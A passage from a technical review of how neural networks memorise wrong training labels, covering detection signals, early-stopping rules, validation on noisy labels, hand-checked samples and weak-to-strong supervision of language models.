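| 80% | 0.977 | 0.846 | 0.722 |

The network had memorised half of the wrong labels by about epoch 20, so most of the epochs in the 50-epoch average come after that point. The average also includes the early epochs, when the losses were far apart, which helps keep the scores up.

Loss measured at a single point in training detects wrong labels less well once the network has memorised them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li and colleagues measured the loss of a pretrained image network on the "worst" crowd labels for CIFAR-10. The AUROC for detecting wrong labels fell from 0.980 after two epochs to 0.757 after 40, when the network had fitted 99% of them. It stayed above 0.5 because a memorised wrong label tends to keep a slightly higher loss than a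 correct one.

Even with a good ranking, the number of examples to discard depends on the noise rate, which a team usually does not know.

### Predictions that change

Baygorrea and Gomes also tested scores that ignore the given label and use only the network's predictions. One was the share of epochs in which an example's predicted class changed. Another, the temporal variance, measured how much the predicted probabilities varied during training.

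These scores improve with time, at least at low noise rates. At 20% noise, temporal variance had an AUROC of 0.619 over the first 10 epochs and 0.969 over the first 50. As the network memorises a mislabelled digit, its output moves from the true class to the wrong label, while its output for most correctly labelled digits stays the same. The score therefore works only after some memorisation, whereas the loss works best before it. At 80% noise, neither score rose above 0.66 over 50 epochs.

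### Stopping by training accuracy

Other methods estimate when to stop training rather than which labels are wrong. *Identifying Training Stop Point with Noisy Labeled Data* (Kamabattula, Devarajan and colleagues, 2020) uses only the accuracy on the given training labels, which fluctuates early in training and becomes smoother as the network starts to fit wrong labels. The method adds up the rises and the falls separately over blocks of five to seven epochs, finds where each total first drops below its average, and picks a stopping epoch between those two points.

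On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the rule stopped at the epoch with the best test accuracy, or within two points of it. But the researchers' other figures show that a good stopping epoch can come after much of the damage. For CIFAR-100 with 40% pair-flip noise, they report that at the best epoch the network matched 65.0% of the correct labels, and that 71.8% of all the labels it matched were correct. Since 60% of the labels are correct, M follows:

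1. The network matched correct labels on 0.60 × 0.650, or 39%, of all the examples.
2. It matched the given label on 0.39/0.718, or about 54%, of all the examples.
3. The difference, about 15% of all the examples, consists of matched wrong labels. Dividing by the noise rate of 40% gives an M of about 38%.

With 50% symmetric noise on the same dataset, the corresponding M is about 2%. So under pair-flip noise, the network had begun to confuse neighbouring classes well before its accuracy peaked, and some of the 38% is class-level confusion rather than memorisation.

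The rule itself stopped training later, when M was about 77%, yet test accuracy was only 1.5 points below its best value of 43.7%. A network stopped near its best epoch can still have learned the errors.

### Label Wave

Yuan, Feng and Liu (2024), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, proposed a rule that uses predictions instead of training accuracy. It is called Label Wave and works as follows:

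1. After each epoch, record the class that the network predicts for every training example.
2. Count the examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch.
3. Average this count over the last k epochs to smooth out random variation.
4. Save the network whenever the average reaches a new low.
5. Stop when the average has failed to reach a new low for a set number of epochs, called the patience, and return the saved network.

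The count falls at first, as the network learns what examples of each class have in common and its predictions settle. It rises when the network starts to fit wrong labels, because the weight changes this requires also disturb its predictions for other examples. Much later it falls again, as the network comes to reproduce every label. Yuan and colleagues observed this disturbance in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. After the first low point, the network could no longer classify more than half of the correctly labelled training images correctly for eight epochs in a row.

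They compared the test accuracy of the saved network with the best accuracy at any epoch of the same run. The difference was below one percentage point for symmetric and instance-dependent noise at rates from 10% to 80%. It was between 0.1 and 0.5 points for the crowd labels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 0.4 points for the million clothing photographs labelled from sellers' text.

Label Wave finds a good epoch, but even the best epoch may have low test accuracy. At 80% noise, the best test accuracy was 37.5% with symmetric errors and 20.6% with errors that depended on the image. Label Wave came within about half a percentage point of both.

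The rule also works only when there is a disturbance to detect. Yuan and colleagues write that it does not apply when there is very little noise or when strong regularisation keeps the predictions stable, and that early stopping may be unnecessary in those cases. Baygorrea and Gomes saw the same limit in their own version of the method. At noise rates from 20% to 80%, changing the patience did not change the stopping epoch in any of 40 runs. With correct labels, the median stopping epoch rose from 12 to 19 to 37 as the patience increased from 3 to 5 to 10.

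The smoothing matters more. At 80% noise, when the average covered five epochs instead of one, training stopped about two epochs later, and accuracy fell short of the best epoch by 5.6 points instead of 1.1.

### Susceptibility

Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, measure how readily a network fits new wrong labels. They first compared two networks of the same design, one trained on correct CIFAR-10 labels (95% test accuracy) and the other on labels with 50% noise (58% test accuracy). They then trained each network on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The more accurate network predicted "deer" until the 99th step, while the other switched to "cat" after two.

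Training to the point of surrender would be slow, so their measure, susceptibility, uses a single step on a small batch:

1. Take a small batch of inputs, which need no labels, and give each one a random class.
2. After each epoch of ordinary training, compute the network's loss on this batch.
3. Copy the network, train the copy for one step on the batch, and compute the loss again.
4. Record how far the loss fell, discard the copy and continue ordinary training.
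5. Average the recorded falls over all the epochs so far.

susceptibility after t epochs = (1/t) × sum of (loss before the step − loss after the step)

The batch never affects the real network. Averaging over the whole run is necessary because many training schedules shrink the step size towards zero, so a single late measurement would always be small.

Susceptibility had a correlation of 0.884 with M across image networks of many designs trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, so it accounts for about 78% of the variation in M between them. It does not give the value of M or identify the memorised examples.

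The researchers use susceptibility to random labels to choose between networks. They keep those with low susceptibility and high accuracy on the given training labels, since a network that resists random labels but matches most of its training set has probably fitted mainly the correct labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the networks chosen this way had an average test accuracy of 76.2%, compared with 77.9% for those chosen using the true labels.

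Their reasoning assumes that a good network finds wrong labels hard to fit. But a network that had learned from sellers' labels to call dome lamps "pendant lamps" could have high accuracy on the given labels and still resist fitting random ones, so it could pass both tests. Forouzesh and colleagues report that their method also works on datasets with human errors, including the clothing photographs and the crowd labels for CIFAR-10. The crowd labels are a fairly mild test, because a network can ignore most of those errors early in training.

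### Two proposals from 2026

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, examine the gradient of each example's loss with respect to the weights of the last layer. They measure how many different directions these gradients take, using a quantity called the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−sum of p × log p)

Here p is the share of the total variation along one direction, and the sum covers all directions. The effective rank is 10 if the variation is spread equally over ten directions, and 1 if it all lies along one. Wrong labels pull the weights in unusual directions, so the rank should rise while the network is fitting those labels and fall afterwards.

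The researchers observed this rise and fall on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with symmetric noise, in a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and vision transformers, and also on the crowd labels for CIFAR-10. The peak rank was 29 with correct labels and 97 with 60% noise. At the peak, they calculated how far the rank would drop without each example. Of the 100 examples with the largest effect, between 69% and 96% had wrong labels under symmetric noise, and 94% did with the crowd labels. These figures cover only the most extreme examples, so they do not measure how many wrong labels the method would miss. In several settings the rise began before test accuracy fell, but the researchers identified its start only after training had ended.

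*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* adds a second output layer, or head, to a network during ordinary training. Each training example gets an extra, fixed random label, which the head learns to predict from the activations of the last hidden layer. Only the head learns from these labels. It can predict them only if the activations differ enough between examples, so its accuracy indicates how much the network has stored about individual examples.

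The researchers tested the method on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the head eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels. Its accuracy began to rise shortly before the gap between training and test accuracy opened at around epoch 20. As a control, they froze the network after each epoch and trained a fresh head on it. These heads did badly on the early versions of the network, so the rise came from changes in the network, not from the head's longer training.

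They also trained the ImageNet network to prevent the head from succeeding. This raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, with substantial gains when they injected wrong labels, but the same penalty lowered test accuracy on CIFAR-100. A head's accuracy therefore indicates a capacity to store individual examples, which can be useful for rare ones. It reached 70% on a dataset whose labels are mostly correct, so it would not show whether any of the stored labels are wrong.

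### Estimating the noise rate from a trained model

The gradient pattern that Li and colleagues use is less affected by memorisation than the loss is. Their method flags an example if its pattern inside the network fits another class better than its labelled class. The share of flagged examples also gives an estimate of the noise rate without a threshold, true labels or further training. The table gives the results for a pretrained vision transformer, averaged over five runs on 5,000 training images.

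| Labels | True noise rate | Estimate after 2 epochs | Estimate after 40 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, correct | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric noise | 20.3% | 21.8% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 16.5% | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 39.4% | 38.8% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-100, correct | 0.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric noise | 19.7% | 27.6% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100N | 41.3% | 40.3% | 19.2% |

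After 40 epochs, the estimates for 20% symmetric noise are within one percentage point of the true rate. The estimate for the crowd labels on CIFAR-100 (CIFAR-100N) is 19.2%, which is less than half the true rate and the same as the estimate for symmetric noise at half that rate. Counting the examples where the network's prediction differs from the label gives 0.0% for CIFAR-100N, because by then the network reproduces the labels.

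The estimate depends on the precision of the flags (the share of flagged examples whose labels are wrong) and their recall (the share of wrong labels that the method flags).

estimate = true noise rate × recall / precision

For symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, precision was 97%, which implies a recall of about 95%, so the number of labels flagged was close to the number that were wrong. For the crowd labels, precision was 96% but recall was only 45%, so about 19% of the labels were flagged (41.3% × 0.45/0.96), although 41.3% were wrong.

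Confusion between similar classes explains part of the low recall, since the method caught 28% of the errors within a broad group of classes and 54% of the errors between groups. But only 35% of the errors were within a group, and if the method had caught 54% of all the errors, the estimate would still have been only about 23%. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from errors between groups, which the method also misses far more often than random errors.

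Another experiment, in which Li and colleagues gave each image in CIFAR-10H the label of one randomly chosen annotator, suggests a reason. About 62% of the wrong labels, but only 10% of the correct ones, were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators had chosen the true class. The method caught 11% to 18% of the errors on these images and 39% of the errors on the others. People often mislabel images that share features with the wrong class, so the network needs to change less to fit those labels. If many images of one class get the same wrong label, the average pattern that the method computes for the wrong class from the given labels will also include them.

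The estimate of 40.3% after two epochs looks much better, but part of the agreement may be accidental. At that stage the method also flagged 9% of CIFAR-100 images when every label was correct, because the network had not yet learned all the classes. Such false alarms can offset missed errors. However, the early estimates for individual classes also had a correlation of 0.93 with the true noise rates, measured over the whole training set.

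The method did much worse on text. In a set of news articles where 37.4% of the human labels were wrong, its estimates of that share were between 0.6% and 1.0% in five runs with one fitted language model, and between 5.3% and 8.1% with a larger model.

Li and colleagues regard the estimate from a fitted model as a lower bound. This is reasonable for images, because at least 90% of the flags were right in nearly all the settings with known true classes. A high estimate is therefore good evidence of wrong labels, but a low one does not show that the labels are clean.

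The missed errors still reduce test accuracy. Removing the flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise from 54.1% to 86.9%. With the crowd labels, which have a lower noise rate, accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 75.7%. Training on correct labels gave 90.8%.

### Errors that the network finds natural

Signals from the training run mainly show when a network is fitting labels that differ from those of similar examples. To fit such a label, the network has to change its predictions, which raises the loss, makes other predictions less stable and produces gradients in unusual directions. Errors that follow a learnable pattern may have none of these effects.

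If sellers list 90 of every 100 dome lamps as pendant lamps, a network that learns this pattern gives "pendant lamp" a probability of about 0.9 for a dome. Its loss is 0.11 on each of the 90 wrong labels and 2.3 on each of the ten correct ones, so sorting by loss would rank the correct labels as the most suspect. The network would predict "pendant lamp" early in training and later memorise the ten correct labels as exceptions. Any rise in Label Wave's count or in the effective rank would come from fitting those ten. The average gradient pattern for pendant lamps would include the 90 domes, so the method of Li and colleagues would probably flag the ten correct labels too.

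None of these studies tested its signal on the marketplace data, where the network repeated up to 70% of the sellers' mistakes on new products. A direct test would split the errors by whether networks repeat them when trained without the mislabelled example, then compute each signal separately for the two groups. The CIFAR-100 results are consistent with the lamp example, since the network had matched over a third of the pair-flip errors by its best epoch, and the gradient method caught the fewest errors between similar classes.

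Better signals of this kind would not solve the problem completely. If "pendant lamp" were the right category for domes and ten sellers had made a mistake, the titles, labels and training run would be the same, so no calculation that uses only these can separate the two cases. Separating them takes information from outside the dataset, for example from a person who knows the categories and checks a sample of domes.

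## Held-out data whose labels are also noisy

Correcting labels by hand is slow, so many teams validate on unchecked data. They hold out part of the dataset, wrong labels included, and keep the version of the network that matches the most held-out labels. This noisy validation accuracy sometimes leads to nearly the same choice as correct labels would, but in other cases it favours networks that repeat the labellers' mistakes.

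### When the best noisy score belongs to the best network

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave a theoretical justification for noisy validation. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The noise is class-conditional.
- In every class, the true label is more common than any single wrong label.
- At least one of the classifiers under consideration is right about every input.

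Under these conditions, the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on the noisy labels is 1 − r, where r is the noise rate, and only a classifier that always predicts the true label reaches it.

The proof expresses noisy accuracy in terms of two tables. T(y, k) is the share of class y that the labellers marked as k, and F(y, k) is the share of class y that the network classifies as k. Within a class, class-conditional errors are independent of the network's output on held-out inputs, so the two shares multiply:

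noisy accuracy = sum of P(y) × T(y, k) × F(y, k) over all pairs of y and k

Here P(y) is the share of all examples that belong to class y. The network scores best on class y by always predicting y, the most common label in that class. Each input from class y that it assigns to class k instead lowers its expected score by T(y, y) − T(y, k).

Suppose annotators label 60% of cats "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "frog". The table compares four hypothetical networks on cats alone.

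| Network | Calls them "cat" | Calls them "dog" | Calls them "frog" | Matches the noisy label | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Confuses some cats with dogs | 80% | 20% | 0% | 54% | 80% |
| Confuses some cats with frogs | 85% | 0% | 15% | 52.5% | 85% |
| Copies the annotators' rates | 60% | 30% | 10% | 46% | 60% |

The perfect network scores highest, although it matches only 60% of the labels. The network that reproduces the annotators' error rates scores lowest, because its mistakes on cats coincide with theirs only by chance. Validation on noisy labels therefore penalises a network for repeating the annotators' errors at the class level.

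Chen and colleagues also bound a network's true error using its accuracy on noisy labels. The true error is at most the gap between 1 − r and that accuracy, divided by the smallest value of T(y, y) − T(y, k). For the cats that smallest value is 0.3, so a gap of 6 points means the true error is at most 20%. Under 45% pair-flip noise it is only 0.1, so a gap of just 2 points gives the same 20% limit.

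A finite validation set adds sampling error. For one network and 1,000 noisy labels, Chen and colleagues calculate at most a 1% chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true noisy accuracy by more than 4.8 points. Picking the best of 100 versions requires a wider margin, because the highest score probably benefited from chance. The same calculation for all 100 versions at once gives 6.8 points.

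### Choosing between imperfect networks

Forouzesh and colleagues object that the theorem does not rank imperfect candidates, and usually all the candidates are imperfect. In the table, for example, the network that confuses cats with dogs scores 1.5 points higher on the noisy labels than the one that confuses cats with frogs, but it is 5 points less accurate on the true labels. It scores higher on the noisy labels because it makes the same kind of mistake as the annotators, though not on the same cats.

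Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, proved that only one type of noise rules out such reversals for every possible set of candidates and every dataset. It is symmetric noise at a rate low enough that the true label is still the most common. With N classes, the two scores then lie on a straight line:

noisy accuracy = r/(N − 1) + (1 − rN/(N − 1)) × clean accuracy

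With ten classes, a gain of one percentage point in clean accuracy raises noisy accuracy by 0.56 percentage points at a noise rate of 40%, but by only 0.11 at 80%. Toner and Storkey plotted both accuracies after each epoch of training on MNIST with 36% symmetric noise, and the results fell almost exactly on the predicted line.

For other types of noise, they show that choosing a model by its noisy accuracy can give poor results. They fitted decision trees, which classify an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, to data with 42% pair-flip noise. The tree depth with the highest noisy accuracy had a clean accuracy 18% below that of the best depth. But when they trained a neural network on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch.

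This also held in experiments with ten noisy versions of standard image datasets and six loss functions, where training stopped once accuracy on the noisy validation set had not improved for ten epochs. On MNIST with symmetric noise, ordinary training to the last epoch gave a test accuracy of 34.2%. Stopping based on noisy validation labels gave 88.4%, and stopping based on correct ones gave 88.3%.

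Across all settings, stopping training based on noisy labels matched stopping based on correct labels 93% of the time. The test for a match was lenient, requiring only that the ranges of three runs overlap. By that rule, an average of 53.9% with a standard deviation of 27.9 points matches an average of 75.1%. But most differences were within a point or two.

Toner and Storkey acknowledge that their theory does not explain why the method works so well for networks. One likely reason is that the candidates are successive versions of the same network. When that network starts to fit class-conditional errors, the rates at which it confuses classes on new inputs move towards the annotators' rates, which lowers both scores together. Trees of different depths may differ more in which classes they confuse, since a shallow tree has too few branches to separate them all.

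The two ways of stopping agreed until a wrong label became as common as the true one, which happened at a noise rate of 33% for the confusion pattern injected into MNIST.

### Stopping rules on handwritten digits

Baygorrea and Gomes compared noisy validation with stopping rules that need no held-out data. They split the MNIST test digits into two halves and added wrong labels to one half by the same rule they used for the training set. They used each method to pick a stopping epoch, then measured clean accuracy on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each method lost relative to the best epoch under symmetric noise, averaged over ten runs.

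| Stopping rule | No noise | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train to the end (200 epochs) | 0.2 | 12.0 | 30.8 | 52.0 | 66.3 |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 0.8 | 12.1 | 28.9 | 50.2 | 65.1 |
| Noisy validation, 5,000 labels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy validation, 1,000 labels | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Noisy validation, 500 labels | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
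| Label Wave, best setting | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |

With up to 60% noise, 500 held-out noisy labels were enough to choose a stopping epoch whose accuracy was within about half a point of the best epoch's. They were not enough at 80% noise, where two epochs that differ by 5 points in clean accuracy differ by only about 0.6 points in noisy accuracy, or three of the 500 digits.

Label Wave, which tracks how many training predictions change between epochs, did about as well as validation on 5,000 noisy labels. The comparison slightly favours Label Wave because the researchers used clean labels to choose its setting from several candidates. It also slightly favours noisy validation because the 5,000 digits came from the test set, whereas in practice a team would have to take them out of its training data.

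The ranking was similar under pair-flip noise. Noisy validation with 1,000 labels lost 0.7 points on average on MNIST and 2.0 on Fashion-MNIST, and Label Wave lost 0.9 and 1.7. Training to the end lost 18 to 20 points. But all the noise in these experiments was class-conditional, and the true label was always the most common in its class, so the noise met the conditions of Chen and colleagues' theorem.

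### Errors that follow the input

Suppose annotators label 60% of blurry cats "dog" and nearly all sharp cats "cat". Over all cats, "cat" may still be the most common label by a wide margin. A network that can recognise blurry cats and calls them dogs matches 60% of their labels but is always wrong, while one that calls them cats matches only 40% but is always right. The wrong network therefore scores higher on blurry cats when the validation labels are noisy in the same way.

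Noise can depend on the input without making the noisy score misleading. If annotators labelled only 30% of the blurry cats "dog", calling them cats would still score higher. Toner and Storkey proved that the best possible classifier also gets the best noisy score whenever the most common label for each input is the true one, even if the noise rate varies between inputs. The score becomes misleading when a wrong label is the most common one for some group of inputs that the network can recognise. The hypothetical pair of models in the section on measurement, where the less accurate one scored ten points higher on noisy data, could arise only with errors of this kind.

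The marketplace data seems to contain many such groups. Rączkowska and colleagues tracked accuracy on validation products whose labels had the same kind of errors as the training labels. With the sellers' labels, the validation curve stayed close to that of a network trained and validated on corrected labels. No type of injected noise produced this result. Yet the sellers' labels led to the lowest accuracy on the clean test set, 63.7%, about 11 points below the corrected labels.

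A rough calculation agrees with the curves. Under symmetric noise the network almost never matches a wrong label, so at a noise rate of 15% its noisy accuracy should be about 0.85 × 72%, or 61%. With the sellers' labels, noisy accuracy exceeds clean accuracy by r(Q − K). If Q is 0.70, K can be at most 0.30, so noisy accuracy is between 70% and 74%. Most of an 11-point loss would therefore not show up in the validation score.

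That comparison validated each network on a different kind of label, so its curves do not show noisy validation choosing the wrong network. This could happen if a team also used the sellers' labels to score the network trained on corrected labels. Suppose that network gave the true category to 57% of the mislabelled products, the rough estimate from the section on human errors, and the seller's category to 20%. Its accuracy on the sellers' labels would be about 69%, slightly below that of the network trained on those labels, even though it is 11 points more accurate on the true categories.

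However, noisy validation would have correctly ranked some of the methods that Rączkowska and colleagues tested. The three that repeated fewer of the sellers' mistakes also did worse on correctly labelled products, so they would have scored below ordinary training on the noisy labels, as they did on the clean test.

In *The Achilles' Heel of AI*, a paper on training data for defence and disaster response, Cook and Klawa (2025) introduced the same systematic errors into the training and validation labels. Validation accuracy stayed high even when 25% of the labels were wrong.

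This is weak evidence on its own, because the paper does not name the dataset, the network or the rule that produced the errors, and it gives no figure for accuracy on correct labels. Still, if the errors had fallen on random examples within each class, no network could have been expected to match more than about 75% of the validation labels. A score close to that of clean training would mean that the network could predict from the input which label the errors would produce. The marketplace study, which published its data and code, supports the same conclusion much more strongly.

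Validation on noisy labels can work about as well as validation on correct ones, even when the errors are real. Chen and colleagues tested this on the million clothing photographs labelled from sellers' text, using either 14,000 noisy labels or 14,000 correct ones to pick the best epoch. With ordinary training, test accuracy was 69.1% when they used the noisy labels and 69.0% when they used the correct ones. With DivideMix, a stronger method that trains two networks, the figures were 74.2% and 74.7%.

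The choice of epoch made little difference in this experiment, because with ordinary training the best epoch was only about one point better than the last. The candidates were also all versions of a network trained on the same sellers' labels. If each had learned the sellers' mistakes to a similar degree, the noisy score would be too high for all of them by about the same amount, and their ranking would stay the same.

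### Memorisation and the number of labels

Noisy validation also does not directly measure M, the memorised fraction. Forouzesh and colleagues make this objection in support of susceptibility, their measure of how readily a network fits new random labels. In their experiments with 10% label noise, some networks memorised every wrong training label and still had high test accuracy, while others memorised less and were no more accurate.

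The objection is correct, but its importance depends on the team's goal. Under symmetric noise, accuracy on noisy labels is determined exactly by accuracy on clean labels, so a team that only wants an accurate network doesn't need to know M. Finding out whether the network has stored individual wrong labels requires looking at the training set.

Their other objection is that the number of noisy labels worth one correct label depends on the noise rate and the network's error rate, and a team usually knows neither. For a network that is 90% accurate on ten classes, the straight-line formula gives about 9 noisy labels for each correct one to estimate accuracy with the same precision at 40% symmetric noise, and about 140 at 80%.

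Forouzesh and colleagues measured how well each approach ranked networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise. They compared each ranking with the ranking by test accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely.

| Number of held-out examples | Noisy validation accuracy | Susceptibility and training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.244 | 0.792 |
| 128 | 0.458 | 0.890 |
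| 512 | 0.799 | 0.876 |
| 1,024 | 0.830 | 0.877 |
| 2,048 | 0.902 | 0.917 |
| 8,192 | 0.940 | 0.923 |
| 10,000 | 0.956 | 0.914 |

They conclude that noisy validation needs about ten times as much held-out data as their method to reach the same correlation. This is roughly right for small sets, where noisy validation needed about 2,000 labels to match the correlation their method reached with 128 examples. But their method hardly improved with more data, and noisy validation overtook it at 8,192 labels.

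The two columns are also not strictly comparable. Forouzesh and colleagues first discarded about half of the networks for high susceptibility, then calculated the correlation for their own method only on the rest. Their method does have the practical advantage that its small batch needs no labels, so the whole dataset is available for training.

### Checking a sample by hand

A team can find out whether its noisy validation score is misleading by correcting some of the held-out labels. The procedure has five steps:

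1. Before training, set aside the held-out data and remove near-copies of training examples.
2. Draw a random sample from all the held-out data.
3. Have people who know the categories label the sample without seeing the given label or the network's output. A reviewer who sees "pendant lamp" next to a dome may accept it.
4. Set aside examples for which more than one label is defensible, so that reasonable answers do not count as repeated errors.
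5. Compare the new labels with the given ones, and compute Q, K and C for each network.

Checking only the examples where the network disagrees with the given label saves work but cannot measure Q. A repeated error is one where the network and the label agree, so this check would miss every repeated error and Q would always come out as zero.

Suppose reviewers check the labels of 1,000 held-out products and find that 150 are wrong. The network gives the seller's wrong category to 90 of these, the true category to 30 and some other category to 30. It gives the true category to 640 of the 850 correctly labelled products. Then Q is 0.60, K is 0.20 and C is about 0.75. The network's noisy accuracy is 73% and its clean accuracy is 67%, so the noisy score is 6 points too high.

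The standard error of Q is the square root of Q(1 − Q)/n, where n is the number of mislabelled examples in the sample. The table gives 95% margins of error.

| Q | 100 mislabelled examples | 1,000 mislabelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | ±7.8 points | ±2.5 points |
| 0.50 | ±9.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| 0.70 | ±9.0 points | ±2.8 points |

One hundred mislabelled examples are enough to distinguish a network that repeats most errors from one that repeats few. At a noise rate of 15%, finding that many requires checking about 670 labels. Finding 1,000 requires checking about 6,700 labels at the same rate, or about 33,000 at a noise rate of 3%.

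The remaining noisy labels are still useful, because a team can measure noisy accuracy on the whole validation set and subtract r(Q − K), estimated from the corrected sample. In the example above, with 40,000 validation products in total, this would reduce the margin of error on clean accuracy from ±2.9 points to about ±2.2. The same corrected sample can score any number of other networks without further labelling. If r(Q − K) is about the same for all of them, noisy accuracy ranks them correctly, and the team can use the full noisy set for small decisions such as when to stop training.

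To judge whether the wrong training labels caused a high Q, the team still needs a network trained on correct labels as a control. If that is too expensive, it can at least compare Q with Q_class. To measure M, the team needs a separate sample of training labels, corrected through the same review process.

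## Language models trained on faulty labels

Correcting a sample by hand requires reviewers who know the right answers. They are hard to find for long mathematical solutions or computer programs, and many teams now have another language model write the labels. The errors in such labels tend to be consistent, as in the GPT-4o mini labels that Kim and colleagues studied. People who misunderstand a topic also tend to repeat the same mistake. A model trained on labels with consistent errors can learn the mistake as a rule and apply it to new inputs without memorising any individual wrong label.

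### A weak supervisor and a strong student

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* introduced the standard experiment on this problem. Its researchers expected that people would one day have to supervise models whose work they cannot fully check, and they used a small model to stand in for the fallible person. The experiment involves fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a particular task:

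1. Fine-tune a small language model on true labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label examples that it did not train on, and fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on those labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on the true labels. Its accuracy, the ceiling, shows what the larger model can do with good supervision.

The score is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes:

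performance gap recovered = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that copied all the supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, and the students almost always beat their supervisors. On 22 language classification tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled its training data. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. When predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10%. The researchers think the students improve because a large pretrained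 model already has much of the ability it needs, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task to do.

### Copying errors within one epoch

The researchers also tracked the student's accuracy on true test labels during training. When the two models were close in size, accuracy usually rose throughout. When the student was much larger, accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch.

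Stopping training at the best point would have avoided the fall, but finding that point required true labels. On the language tasks, stopping by true labels recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and about 10 points more than stopping by accuracy on the supervisor's labels. As with sellers' labels, validating on the supervisor's labels works badly because a student that copied the supervisor perfectly would get a perfect score.

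Here the student repeats the supervisor's errors without memorising them. During the first epoch, it sees each training example for the first time, so it cannot have already stored the label. It gets worse on test examples, which are not in the training data, because it is learning how the supervisor answers, mistakes included. In Feldman's terms, such errors should have a high exclusion probability. Early learning does not protect the student, because the supervisor's errors are part of the pattern it learns first.

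Memorising the training labels could also lower test accuracy, so the researchers measured copying directly through student-supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. A student that was always right would agree with the supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Agreement was often noticeably higher than that, so the students must have repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

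Counted only over the inputs that the supervisor gets wrong, agreement is the repetition rate, Q. The language tasks have two classes, so a student that does not repeat an error gives the true answer. On inputs that the supervisor gets right, agreeing with it and being right are the same thing. The two overall figures therefore differ only on the supervisor's errors, which make up a share r of the inputs:

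agreement − student accuracy = r(2Q − 1)

If a supervisor is wrong on 30% of two-choice questions and its student is right on 80% of them, agreement on 80% of the questions means that the student repeats half of the supervisor's errors (Q = 0.5). Agreement on 86% means that it repeats 60% of them (Q = 0.6).

In OpenAI's experiments, larger student models repeated fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to fit them. Northcutt and colleagues found the opposite on ImageNet, where larger networks matched wrong test labels more often. Pretraining may explain the difference. The OpenAI researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data.

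They also tested a confidence loss, which adds a term that strengthens the student's own predictions even when these contradict the label. Like early-learning regularisation, it relies on the model being right more often than the labels where the two conflict. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly because the student copied fewer mistakes. It also reduced the benefit of using true labels to decide when to stop training. For pairs of very different size, using true labels instead of the supervisor's recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap with plain training, but only about 5 more with the confidence loss. In a few settings, the student's agreement with the supervisor fell below the student's own accuracy. By the formula above, Q was then below 0.5, so those students corrected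 more than half of the supervisor's mistakes.

A high Q still needs a control, and the ceiling model could serve as one because it is the same large model trained on true labels.

The researchers warn that human errors may be easier to copy than those of a small model. Future models will probably have learned a lot about how people behave, including how they would answer, whereas a large model may have no ready representation of a small model's mistakes. In their initial experiments with artificial supervisors, students recovered less of the performance gap when the errors were easier to imitate.

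### Errors that the student can represent

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analysed a simple case of the same problem. Their student is linear, it predicts numbers, and it can represent only some patterns in the inputs. For a student that finds the best fit within those patterns, the squared error splits into two parts:

student's error = error after training on true labels + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

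Suppose a supervisor overestimates the price of large flats and also makes errors that depend on the street. A student that is given only the size of each flat will learn to overestimate large flats too, while the street errors that are unrelated to size will average out. Two sets of supervisors can therefore be equally accurate but produce very different students. In one example, both sets of supervisors have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

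Li and Cai also prove that unlimited unlabelled data cannot always show which supervisor a student should learn from. They construct two situations in which the inputs and the supervisors' answers are the same but the best supervisor differs, so telling the situations apart requires some true labels.

The linear result resembles Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture that a network reproduces label noise on the groups of inputs it can recognise. The result may not hold for a fine-tuned language model, because the proof requires the student to be linear in its labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations for why students outperform their supervisors, including stronger regularisation and stopping training before the student has learned the supervisor's errors.

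### Filtering the supervisor's labels

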